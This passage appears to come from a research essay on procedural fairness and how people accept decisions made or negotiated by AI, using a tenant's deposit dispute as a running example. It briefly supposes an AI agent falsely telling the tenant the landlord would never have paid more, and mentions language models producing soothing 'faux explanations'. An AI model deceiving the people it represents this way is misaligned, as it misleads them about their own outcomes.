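These studies don't establish how much the process matters when the result is very good or very bad. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples, including litigants, employees and students. In most samples, the fairness of the process made a large difference to people's reactions when the outcome was poor and a smaller one when it was good, and the outcome mattered more when the process was unfair. People reacted worst when both were bad.

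In one of the experiments, which measured theft, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg had students do a clerical task and then underpaid some of them. He also varied whether the pay was based on valid information about their work and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Students stole the most money when low pay came with a poor procedure. Wissler's results in Boston also fit the pattern. Litigants who lost rated mediation well above trial, while those who won rated the two about the same.

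Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations, two of which have different implications for a one-off bargain. On the instrumental view, people can tolerate one bad result because a fair procedure promises better results in future. That gives a tenant little reason to accept a bad result if she is moving out and will never deal with the landlord again. Robert Folger's *referent cognitions theory* holds that people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure doesn't justify what they got. A departing tenant can feel this resentment as strongly as anyone, for example if her agent failed to mention the broken extractor fan and she can picture how the negotiation should have gone.

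The review establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results into an average, because the studies measured reactions as different as theft, job commitment and trust in management. Their main table lists only studies that found an interaction on at least one major measure, sometimes out of many. In a study of employees disciplined by their supervisors, 5 of 18 possible interactions were significant. A few studies found no interaction or a reversed one. Reversed interactions were most common when researchers measured people's opinion of themselves, presumably because a student who gets a bad mark on a fair test has nobody else to blame.

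Even with those reservations, the pattern makes the fourth premise less general than it sounds. A poor process should do the most damage when an AI brings back a mediocre deal, and much less when the deal is very good.

### The case for outcomes

Experiments in Sweden suggest that procedures may matter much less than this literature implies. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) reports 27 of them, mostly with high school students. Eighteen used written scenarios. In a typical one, participants said whether they favoured banning religious symbols in local schools, then read what the decision was and whether citizens, politicians or expert officials had made it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about 290 dollars on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how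 the class decided. Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision".

In the first experiment, getting the decision they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having citizens rather than experts decide raised it by only 0.10. The outcome had a significant overall effect in all 27 experiments, and the procedure in only seven. In one of the classroom experiments, an expert made the decision and only some students could discuss the proposal first. Discussion raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.17, but acceptance by a negligible 0.015. The outcome also mattered more than the procedure among 1,001 Swedish adults asked about a local ban on begging.

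The first premise still holds in one sense, because in every experiment people who thought the process fairer were more willing to accept the decision. But for a better procedure to increase acceptance this way, it must first make the process seem fairer, and that must then make people more willing to accept the decision. In the first experiment, a vote by citizens raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a full-scale rise in perceived fairness was associated with a 0.378 rise in acceptance. Each effect is respectable, but multiplying them gives a small effect of 0.108. The evidence for the second step is also partly correlational, because the researchers could assign people a procedure but couldn't control how fair they thought it was.

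The outcome also influenced opinions of the process. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got their way thought the process fairer. The tenant described earlier, who calls the process fair *because* she did well, illustrates the same problem. It is a reason to be wary of any study that relies on people's own ratings of fairness, including the studies of the law students.

Outcomes do not necessarily affect acceptance more than procedures do, however, because the comparison depends on how much the experimenter varies each one. In these experiments the outcome ranged from winning outright to losing outright, while the procedures were usually all respectable ways to make a public decision. The tenant's outcome varies much less, from 400 pounds to 520, but going from arguing in person to saying nothing at all may be a bigger change in procedure than replacing a referendum with a committee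 of experts. Esaiasson and colleagues also studied decisions that affect whole groups, and they note that procedures may matter more when an authority decides about one person.

Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, used a similar design in Portugal and got the opposite ranking. Their 939 respondents imagined a mayor choosing between restoring old municipal buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor either let citizens speak at a public meeting or decided behind closed doors. In other versions, the researchers varied whether he consulted independent experts and whether he published the documents in advance. The procedure affected satisfaction with the mayor's office about twice as much as the outcome did. Both projects were good causes, so people who didn't get their first choice had not lost much, and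 the procedures differed starkly.

The Portuguese respondents were also judging the authority, while the Swedes were judging the decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld, summarising earlier research, report that outcomes matter more for satisfaction with a result, and procedures for opinions of the institution behind it, so the two sets of results don't really contradict each other. A tenant could readily accept 520 pounds from an AI agent she thinks treated her badly and then never use that agent again.

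Other political studies are similarly divided. In *Process vs. Outcome?* (2020), Werner and Marien analysed 12 experiments with 5,352 participants in the Netherlands and Sweden. People thought it fairer when citizens took part than when only representatives decided, even if they disliked the result. This finding is about perceived fairness, though, and the Swedish classroom experiment shows that fairness can rise while acceptance barely changes. Marien and Kern surveyed residents of a Belgian neighbourhood before and after a real referendum there. Political support rose, but only because the winners became more supportive. The losers' support did not fall significantly. Neither involvement nor perceived fairness explained the overall increase.

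Werner and Marien also argue that researchers should compare a participatory process with the existing alternative rather than with an ideal. The same applies to AI negotiation. A tenant whose realistic alternative is a rushed, unpleasant phone call may lose less by delegating than a comparison with a patient, courteous conversation would suggest.

For a fair process to win acceptance, people must also believe it was fair. In a survey experiment and a case study of Swedish politics, Esaiasson and colleagues found that people more readily accepted a decision if they were convinced that politicians had paid attention to their views. But people on the losing side were hard to convince. The people whose acceptance depends most on a fair process may therefore be the least likely to recognize it as fair.

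### How much better must the outcome be?

Some invented numbers help to show what the fourth premise requires. Let *A* be acceptance, *P* how fair the process seems and *O* how good the outcome seems, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

A = 0.1 + 0.5P + 0.5O − 0.3PO

The last term represents Brockner and Wiesenfeld's interaction, in which improving either the process or the outcome makes the other matter less. These exact weights do not come from any study.

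Suppose that someone bargains in person, finds the process fair (P = 0.8) and gets a middling outcome (O = 0.5). Acceptance is then 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.63. If handing the task to AI lowers P to 0.5 and the outcome stays the same, acceptance drops to 0.525. To bring it back to 0.63, the outcome has to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The required improvement depends heavily on how much fairness the person thinks the process has lost:

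| Perceived fairness with AI (P) | Outcome needed to keep acceptance at 0.63 (O) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (no loss) | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 |

If P falls below 0.15, even a perfect outcome is not enough to secure acceptance. That extreme case is the only one in which the fourth premise would hold however good the AI became.

The interaction also means that a worse process reduces acceptance less when the outcome is better. When P falls from 0.8 to 0.5, acceptance drops by 0.105 if O is 0.5, but by only 0.069 if O is 0.9. If an agent regularly wins excellent deals, people could therefore tolerate a process they would resent if the deals were mediocre.

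Suppose O is the share of the 900-pound deposit that the tenant gets back. If she bargains in person and gets 400 pounds, with P at 0.8, her acceptance is about 0.62. If the AI gets her 520 pounds but P falls to 0.5, her acceptance is only 0.55, and she would need about 683 pounds to be as accepting as before. With P at about 0.69 or higher, 520 pounds would be enough. On these weights, improving the agent's process enough to raise P from 0.5 to about 0.69 would do as much for her acceptance as another 163 pounds.

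The equation treats P and O as separate, but in the Swedish experiments a good outcome made the process look fairer. In the first experiment, getting the preferred decision raised perceived fairness by about 0.2. Adding an effect of that size to the model lowers the outcome needed at the old P of 0.5 from 0.80 to about 0.76, so a much better deal is still needed.

More importantly, O is the outcome as the person perceives it. If an AI raises the true value of a deal from 0.5 to 0.8 and the person still thinks it is worth 0.5, acceptance stays at 0.525. People may equally fail to notice a worse deal. The tenant never sees the 400 pounds, so the extra 120 raises her acceptance only if she has some reason to believe in it.

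People probably judge an outcome in large part against what they expected. In Boston, litigants rated the process higher when the result beat their expectations, but their ratings were unrelated to the share of the claim they had won. The tenant's agent could help by telling her what tenants with similar damage usually recover. It could also tell her, falsely, that the landlord would never have paid more than 300, which would raise O without getting her any more money.

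## Aversion to algorithms

In the worked example, delegation lowered the perceived fairness of the process from 0.8 to 0.5. According to the argument, the tenant's absence from the negotiation caused that drop, but she might instead dislike having a machine involved. If so, she would readily accept a deal her brother or a solicitor had negotiated without her, and letting her say more to the AI would do little to reconcile her to the 520 pounds it negotiated.

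### Mistakes that people forgive in humans

*Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. The best-known evidence is in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past applicants had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. All participants then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

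People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both the model and the human perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

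Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human mistakes. Seeing the model's results lowered their confidence in it every time the researchers tested this, while seeing a human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one of four experiments. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

This is a problem for AI representatives. Letting the tenant watch the negotiation might make her feel more involved, but she could also see the agent make a mistake, such as sending the wrong photograph, that she might forgive if her brother had made it.

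### When people prefer the machine

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference among people who had not seen an algorithm make mistakes. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice. Someone who guesses 143, hears 163 and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway, or 50%.

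Logg and colleagues found that when participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards other people's. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting the rank of pop songs, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to prefer human advice.

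The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants preferred the algorithm or were indifferent until they saw it perform.

Another of Logg's experiments comes close to separating dislike of the machine from reluctance to be replaced. In the airline task, 403 participants chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference of 22 percentage points must come from the participants' attachment to their own judgement.

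That supports the idea that people object more to being replaced than to the machine. But the participants also had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's, so some may have chosen their own because they expected them to be more accurate, not because they wanted to take part. The task, ranking states by number of airline passengers, also gives nobody a chance to be heard. And two-thirds preferred the algorithm to themselves, which is evidence against a strong general wish to stay involved.

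### Capability and personal treatment

The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen response to the human will be more favourable than one to the AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

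According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses. This fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Forecasting airline traffic requires no personal treatment, and seeing a model make mistakes makes it look less capable. Even the question about romantic attraction concerned two strangers, so participants had no reason to want the algorithm to understand them personally.

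A deposit dispute has elements of both kinds of task. The tenant might well prefer a machine for finding out what adjudicators usually allow for a scorched worktop. Explaining that her oven was filthy because the extractor fan had been broken for months is more personal. Her attitude to the agent may therefore depend on which of these she thinks will decide the case.

A second large review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, covers 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers' statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks down this average. Negative numbers in the table mean that people favoured the human.

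| Studies in which... | Average effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| AI had extensive autonomy | −0.28 | Yes |
| AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 | No |
| The human was an expert | −0.27 | Yes |
| The human was not an expert | 0.01 | No |
| AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 | Yes |
| AI performed equally well | −0.23 | Yes |
| AI performed better | −0.11 | No |
| The subject was law or public safety | −0.45 | Yes |

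These figures suggest that an AI adjudicator will meet more resistance than an AI negotiator, because the adjudicator replaces an expert while the negotiator usually replaces an amateur. They are also evidence against the fourth premise, since people showed little aversion to AI that performed better than the human. But only 35 of the 440 results come from studies of such AI, and those results may include small effects in either direction. The rows also overlap, since a study with an expert human may also have had a highly autonomous AI, so adding them up for a particular case would be a mistake.

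The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the strongest aversion (−0.83), though that figure comes from only 13 results. Neither finding matters much for a program that negotiates by email, but the contradiction shows how much a review's conclusions can depend on which studies it includes.

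### Aversion since 2015

Aversion seems to have weakened. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. People's feelings about AI changed most, from −0.60 to −0.17. Their judgements of it, such as how competent it was, went from −0.31 to 0.02, and were the only measure to reach about zero. Their behaviour changed least, from −0.32 to −0.19. People can apparently rate an AI as highly as a human and still like it less or avoid using it.

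Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, says resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when tools like ChatGPT appeared. The data can't show this, because the latest studies date from 2023 and the analysis groups all studies since 2020 together. Later studies may also have used different tasks or methods, which could account for some of the decline.

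By 2026 people have had three more years of everyday experience with language models, and the models have become far more capable. Attitudes have probably changed, but experience could push them either way, because regular users learn what a model can do and also see it make mistakes.

Other recent evidence does not point to a general dislike of algorithms. In *In Praise of Computation*, people choosing between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers in a range of scenarios preferred to have an algorithm make decisions about them, especially when it offered a practical advantage.

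But people may be less willing to accept AI when they have to act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they were only evaluating it. A tenant who tells a survey that AI negotiation sounds fine might still hesitate to sign the agreement.

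### What people hold against a machine

People could object to an AI because it makes mistakes, ignores their particular circumstances or cannot respect them, or because nobody is accountable for what it does. Each objection needs a different remedy, and giving people a larger part in the process would help with only some of them.

Mistakes are the best-supported cause of aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst's experiments show directly that seeing errors puts people off, and in the experiment on AI judges described earlier, beliefs about accuracy explained far more of the drop in perceived fairness than voice did. Better performance and some control over the result should both help. On control, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

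The complaint about particular circumstances is also partly about accuracy. According to Claudy, Aquino and Graso's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022), Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people thought hiring and lay-off decisions were less fair when an algorithm drove them, because they saw algorithms as reducing people to numbers and missing the context. Such a decision breaks Leventhal's accuracy rule by leaving out relevant information.

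Many of the algorithms in this research could not ask follow-up questions. A current agent can ask the tenant about her oven and use the answer, which might remove the objection. Lu, who is less optimistic, told MIT that people feel AI can't grasp their personal situation even if it was trained on a wealth of data, because they want to be seen as distinct from everyone else. In Zehnle's analysis, aversion was somewhat weaker when the AI signalled that it recognised people's uniqueness (−0.13 compared with −0.24), but the difference was not statistically significant.

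Someone who wants to be seen as distinct may want respect as well as accuracy. The relational account of voice predicts that a machine will struggle to provide respect, but the evidence is indirect and mixed. Claudy and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ötting and Maier in which fair procedures improved employees' attitudes and behaviour whether the decision came from a human, a robot or a computer system. That is encouraging for AI, but a procedure can be fair because it is consistent and accurate, without conveying respect. Claudy and colleagues also cite research by Granulo and colleagues in which people whose jobs were at stake preferred being replaced by a robot to being replaced by another person. Losing to a machine may be less humiliating because there is no rival to compare oneself with.

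The effect of answerability is harder to isolate. Several researchers, again according to Claudy and colleagues, trace aversion to a belief that machines lack a complete mind and so can't freely choose what they do or reflect on the consequences. Blaming something without those abilities makes little sense. But people who believe this may also expect machines to decide badly, so the belief doesn't show that they care about blame in particular. An experimenter could keep the AI and its decision the same and vary only whether a named person has to explain the decision and apologise for any mistake. Offering compensation instead would make the result harder to interpret, because people might just like the money.

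A solicitor who conceded the oven by mistake would have to face the tenant. If the company behind the agent offers only a help page, she can complain that nobody would answer to her for the same mistake. Giving her more opportunity to state her case would not address that complaint.

### Impartial, but not preferred

Machines seem less likely than people to play favourites. Claudy and colleagues tested how much this matters in three experiments. In the first, about 120 participants imagined applying to two companies, one where an experienced human resources manager would decide and one where an AI would. On average, they expected the AI to be more impartial, with a mean rating of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would), but 77% still chose the human.

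Participants also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, which may explain the paradox. One wrote, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." People may value impartiality in general but still hope the decision-maker will favour them slightly.

The second experiment made the human's bias explicit. The 369 participants considered decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans, and chose between a biased human and an AI that ignored demographic characteristics such as race and gender. The human was chosen by 63% of participants when the bias favoured them and by 19% when it went against them. When participants didn't know whether the bias favoured them, 63% chose the AI.

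In the third experiment, 318 participants imagined themselves as retail managers whom others in their industry either respected or looked down on, and chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new job. Among the respected managers, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of the others. The prospect of bias therefore increased support for the AI, but most people who expected others to look down on them still chose the human. Claudy and colleagues write in their abstract that the preference for humans reverses when human bias is salient, but it reversed only in the second experiment. The results may differ because the researchers told participants in the second experiment that the official was biased, while participants in the third had to infer bias from their standing in the industry.

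All the choices were hypothetical, and participants in the second experiment were told by the researchers that the AI was impartial. Real applicants might doubt the same claim from a company. Still, the results suggest that a tenant who expects her landlord to look down on her will be more willing to let an AI speak for her than one who thinks she can charm him. An AI representative takes the tenant's side, so it isn't impartial, but it lets her keep her accent, age or manner out of the conversation.

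### Choosing an algorithm and liking its decision

These studies mostly measure what people would choose, but the four-premise argument is about what they accept afterwards. In *Ruled by robots* (*Public Choice*), Chugunova and Luhan (2024) measured both.

The participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting exercise and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them up and told each pair that a third party would redistribute their earnings. Each person chose whether the third party would be an algorithm or a human with no stake in the result. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was selected at random. They did this six times with different partners. They learned what had happened to their tokens only at the end, when they also rated each decision on a seven-point scale.

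The algorithm copied the pattern of choices in a survey of 506 people. For example, about 76% of those surveyed left the tokens alone when one player had earned 100 from the counting exercise and the other none, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of about 76%. Participants knew that the algorithm was based on a survey about fair distributions, but not exactly how it worked.

Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to want it mainly as protection against bias, so in one version of the experiment they revealed which of two paintings each person liked. Even such a trivial preference can lead people to favour their own group. The algorithm's share barely changed, from 63.3% to 63.9%. This doesn't contradict Claudy's results, because a shared taste in paintings poses a much milder threat of bias than an official known to discriminate.

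Yet people rated decisions by humans about a quarter of a point higher on both satisfaction and fairness. The researchers compared each participant's ratings of different decisions, adjusting for how many tokens the person had gained or lost. The difference in fairness is uncertain. It only approached statistical significance in that analysis, and it was smaller and not significant when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings.

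The decision itself mattered more than who made it. Losing tokens overall lowered satisfaction by about half a point and perceived fairness by 0.9. A decision that followed no consistent principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort, lowered perceived fairness by 1.4. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time, compared with 3% for humans, because it handled each type of token separately. But participants judged its inconsistent decisions no more harshly than a human's, whereas people in Dietvorst's experiments lost confidence in the model faster than in a human.

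Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no detectable difference to people's ratings. Having a choice at all also made no detectable difference when the researchers compared these participants with another 134 who had none. But in Latour's experiment, only defendants who had chosen their own lawyer were significantly more satisfied than those whose case went to a single investigator. People may care more about choosing who argues for them than about choosing who judges them, and an AI representative is more like a lawyer than a judge.

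People's willingness to delegate is therefore poor evidence that they will accept the outcome. The tenant might choose the agent without hesitation, get her 520 pounds and still be a little less pleased than if a person had won her the same amount. On these figures, the loss would be small. A quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale of the earlier example, which would lower the perceived fairness of her process from 0.8 to 0.76. That is well above 0.69, the level at which 520 pounds was enough to make up for the change. But Chugunova and Luhan's participants had no say in the decision, whether a person or a machine made it, so their ratings measure only the effect of replacing a person with a machine. If delegation lowers the tenant's acceptance by much more than that, her own absence from the bargaining is the more likely cause.

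## Decisions by AI judges and arbitrators

A tenant can still present her own case to an AI adjudicator, so the argument's third premise, that handing a task to AI removes or weakens participation, looks least plausible in adjudication. The premise would still hold if people felt that speaking to a machine didn't count as being heard.

People tend to think a procedure is less fair when an AI decides instead of a human. The size of this difference is called the *human-AI fairness gap*. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) measured it in two large American experiments, which also tested whether people value a hearing before a machine.

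### Three cases that John Smith loses

In September 2020 the researchers asked 1,710 people to read about a dispute involving a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one version, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens, and the case goes to arbitration. In another, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he has robbed a bank, a teller has died of a heart attack, and he asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John loses in every version and is refused the refund, refused bail or given the maximum sentence of 15 years.

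The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the researchers described both as very accurate. They also varied at random whether John had a hearing. If he appeared before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied whether the decision was *interpretable*, meaning that anyone could follow the reasoning as a flowchart, see how much each factor counted and work out how different facts would have changed the result. Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

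Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when an algorithm decided. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised them by about 0.30. The researchers then repeated the bail case with 5,086 new participants in March 2021. The algorithm lowered ratings by 0.58, while a hearing raised them by 0.29 and an interpretable decision by 0.30.

A drop of 0.58 on a seven-point scale is about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the earlier worked example. A moderately better outcome could make up for that loss.

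Chen and colleagues thought people might mind an algorithm less when it was checking a camera lens than when it was judging a man's guilt. Participants rated the algorithm below the human by 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. This is the order the researchers expected, but the differences between these gaps were not statistically significant. The type of case had a much larger effect on the ratings. Even when a human decided, participants rated the refund arbitration about 1.0 point below the bail decision and 1.4 below the sentencing. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have sympathised more with a disappointed customer than with a bank robber. A deposit dispute is most like the refund case, so the tenant may think little of the procedure whether a human or an algorithm runs it.

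People do not always favour the human. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reviews several studies that found the reverse. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered university admissions decisions fairer when an algorithm made them. Miller and Keiser found that Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the local force. Nagtegaal found that public employees considered an algorithm fairer for simple tasks and a human fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify. Calculating a worktop's depreciation might count as simple, but deciding whose account of the oven to believe probably would not.

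### Which procedures close the gap

A hearing and an interpretable decision both make an AI judge seem fairer, but they do the same for a human judge. Whether they close the gap therefore depends on what the human offers. The published regression results for the bail experiment give these approximate ratings, on the assumption that a hearing adds the same amount whether or not the decision is interpretable:

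| What John gets | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a hearing nor an interpretable decision | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| A hearing only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| An interpretable decision only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Both | 5.1 | 4.4 |

An AI judge that offers both improvements scores about the same as a human judge who offers neither, and Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. An AI judge that offers only one scores 0.2 to 0.3 points below that human judge. In every row, which compares judges offering the same thing, the human scores at least half a point higher.

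Chen and colleagues call this *algorithmic offsetting*. The extra features make up for people's objection to the machine without removing it. Offsetting could still be useful where human procedures are poor. If a human adjudicator would only read the tenant's file and send her an unexplained figure, an AI that listened to her for half an hour and explained its reasoning might seem just as fair. It might also be affordable, since an AI's time costs much less than an adjudicator's. But a court that already holds hearings and explains its rulings would seem less fair if it replaced its judges with such an AI.

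If the third premise is right, a hearing before a machine should be worth little. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the AI judge's rating by 0.23 points and the human judge's by 0.36. In the smaller 2020 experiment, the figures were 0.13 and 0.47. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a difference, because neither difference was statistically significant. However, the hearing raised the AI's rating by less in both experiments, and roughly pooling them gives a difference of about 0.17 points, on the edge of significance. The most likely interpretation is that people do count a hearing before a machine as being heard, but value it somewhat less than a hearing before a person. That would fit the relational account of voice.

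### Why the AI judge seemed less fair

Participants in the bail experiment also gave opinions that might explain the gap. They estimated how often the decision-maker was correct and rated how thoroughly it had considered the facts, how well it had understood John's perspective and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his arguments. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. If replacing the judge with an algorithm makes people expect more mistakes, and that makes them think the procedure less fair, then beliefs about accuracy mediate part of the gap.

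In the analysis, accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%. If these shares can be added, about 30% of the gap remains unexplained. Participants believed the algorithm was less accurate even though the researchers had told them it was very accurate.

The researchers gave John the same opportunity to speak whether a human or an algorithm decided, and participants didn't think the algorithm had deprived him of his say. The small 2% figure is therefore evidence against the third premise, but not against the second, that having a say makes a process seem fair. Ratings fell when the researchers denied John a hearing, which supports the second premise.

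Chen and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory. They randomly assigned people a human or an algorithm, but they couldn't randomly assign beliefs about accuracy. The estimates are right only if nothing else influences both those beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but a general dislike of technology could also influence both, and they acknowledge that no test can verify the assumption. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair might have rated its accuracy lower to be consistent. The voice question asked what John felt, while the others asked what participants themselves thought.

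Other evidence does support the role of accuracy. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Wang (2018) found that telling people how accurate various bail procedures were changed how fair they thought the procedures were. The gap could therefore narrow, because people can learn that a machine is accurate much more easily than they can learn that it respects them. The participants of 2020 and 2021 had also never used ChatGPT, but the newer experiments described below still find that people rate a decision by AI alone as less fair, so familiarity has evidently not removed the gap.

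### Giving reasons

John could work out an interpretable decision for himself by studying the flowchart. A stated reason is more direct, because he can read why he lost. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read three official letters refusing an asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's request for a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student's application for a master's degree in psychology. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

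The researchers also varied the explanation. Some letters gave none, and others said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which the researchers call a placebo because it gives no information. A third group stated the general rule, for example that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The rest added something about the person's own case, either the cause of the refusal (the centres she chose were full) or what would have changed it (she could have had a place further from home).

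| Explanation in the letter | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Cause of the refusal | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| What would have changed it | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The gains are measured on a seven-point scale against a letter that gave no explanation, and are adjusted for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood. Individual reasons helped the automated decisions more than the human ones, so the gap between them shrank to about a third of its original size. It practically disappeared in the university case, but a significant difference of about 0.3 remained in the daycare case.

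An automated letter that explained the cause of the refusal scored about 0.6 points higher for fairness than an unexplained letter from a human. The reasons therefore mattered more than who decided, which is a stronger offsetting effect than Chen and colleagues found. The studies are only loosely comparable, though, because Henning and Langenbach's measure averaged the fairness of the decision with that of the procedure, and their participants barely distinguished between the two. A good reason may have raised scores partly by persuading people that the refusal was correct.

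This suggests that a letter saying "we allowed 280 pounds because the check-in photographs show no mark on the worktop" would improve the tenant's view of an AI adjudicator far more than a page on how carefully the system was built. Language models can write such a letter for every case at almost no cost. But the placebo also raised ratings, and in the university case a human's empty reference to the regulations did as well as individual reasons, so people apparently give some credit for the form of an explanation. Chen and colleagues worry about "faux explanations" that soothe people without being true, which a language model could produce just as cheaply.

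### A human who checks

Courts and agencies rarely let an algorithm decide alone. More often it makes a recommendation and a person takes the decision, and the person may study the recommendation closely or just approve it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared four arrangements for predicting crime, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with towns:

- a human decided without an algorithm;
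- a human decided and used the algorithm's assessment as additional information;
- a human decided but usually relied on the algorithm's assessment;
- the algorithm decided.

Participants didn't learn the result of any case, so they couldn't have been reacting to a bad one. They considered a human who used the algorithm as additional information the fairest, and the algorithm alone the least fair. They didn't seem to care much whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. Beliefs about accuracy again explained part of the differences. People may prefer the combination because they want the machine's information but also want somebody to be able to overrule it.

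A larger study of courts, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision was made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to a University of Hong Kong summary, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026).

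Participants again thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding even a brief human review removed the gap entirely. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this makes room for *human-washing*, the use of token human oversight to make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. An organisation could have an AI decide thousands of deposit disputes, pay someone to glance at each ruling, and get nearly as much credit as it would for careful human judgement. These experiments can't settle the moral question of whether acceptance won this way is worth anything.

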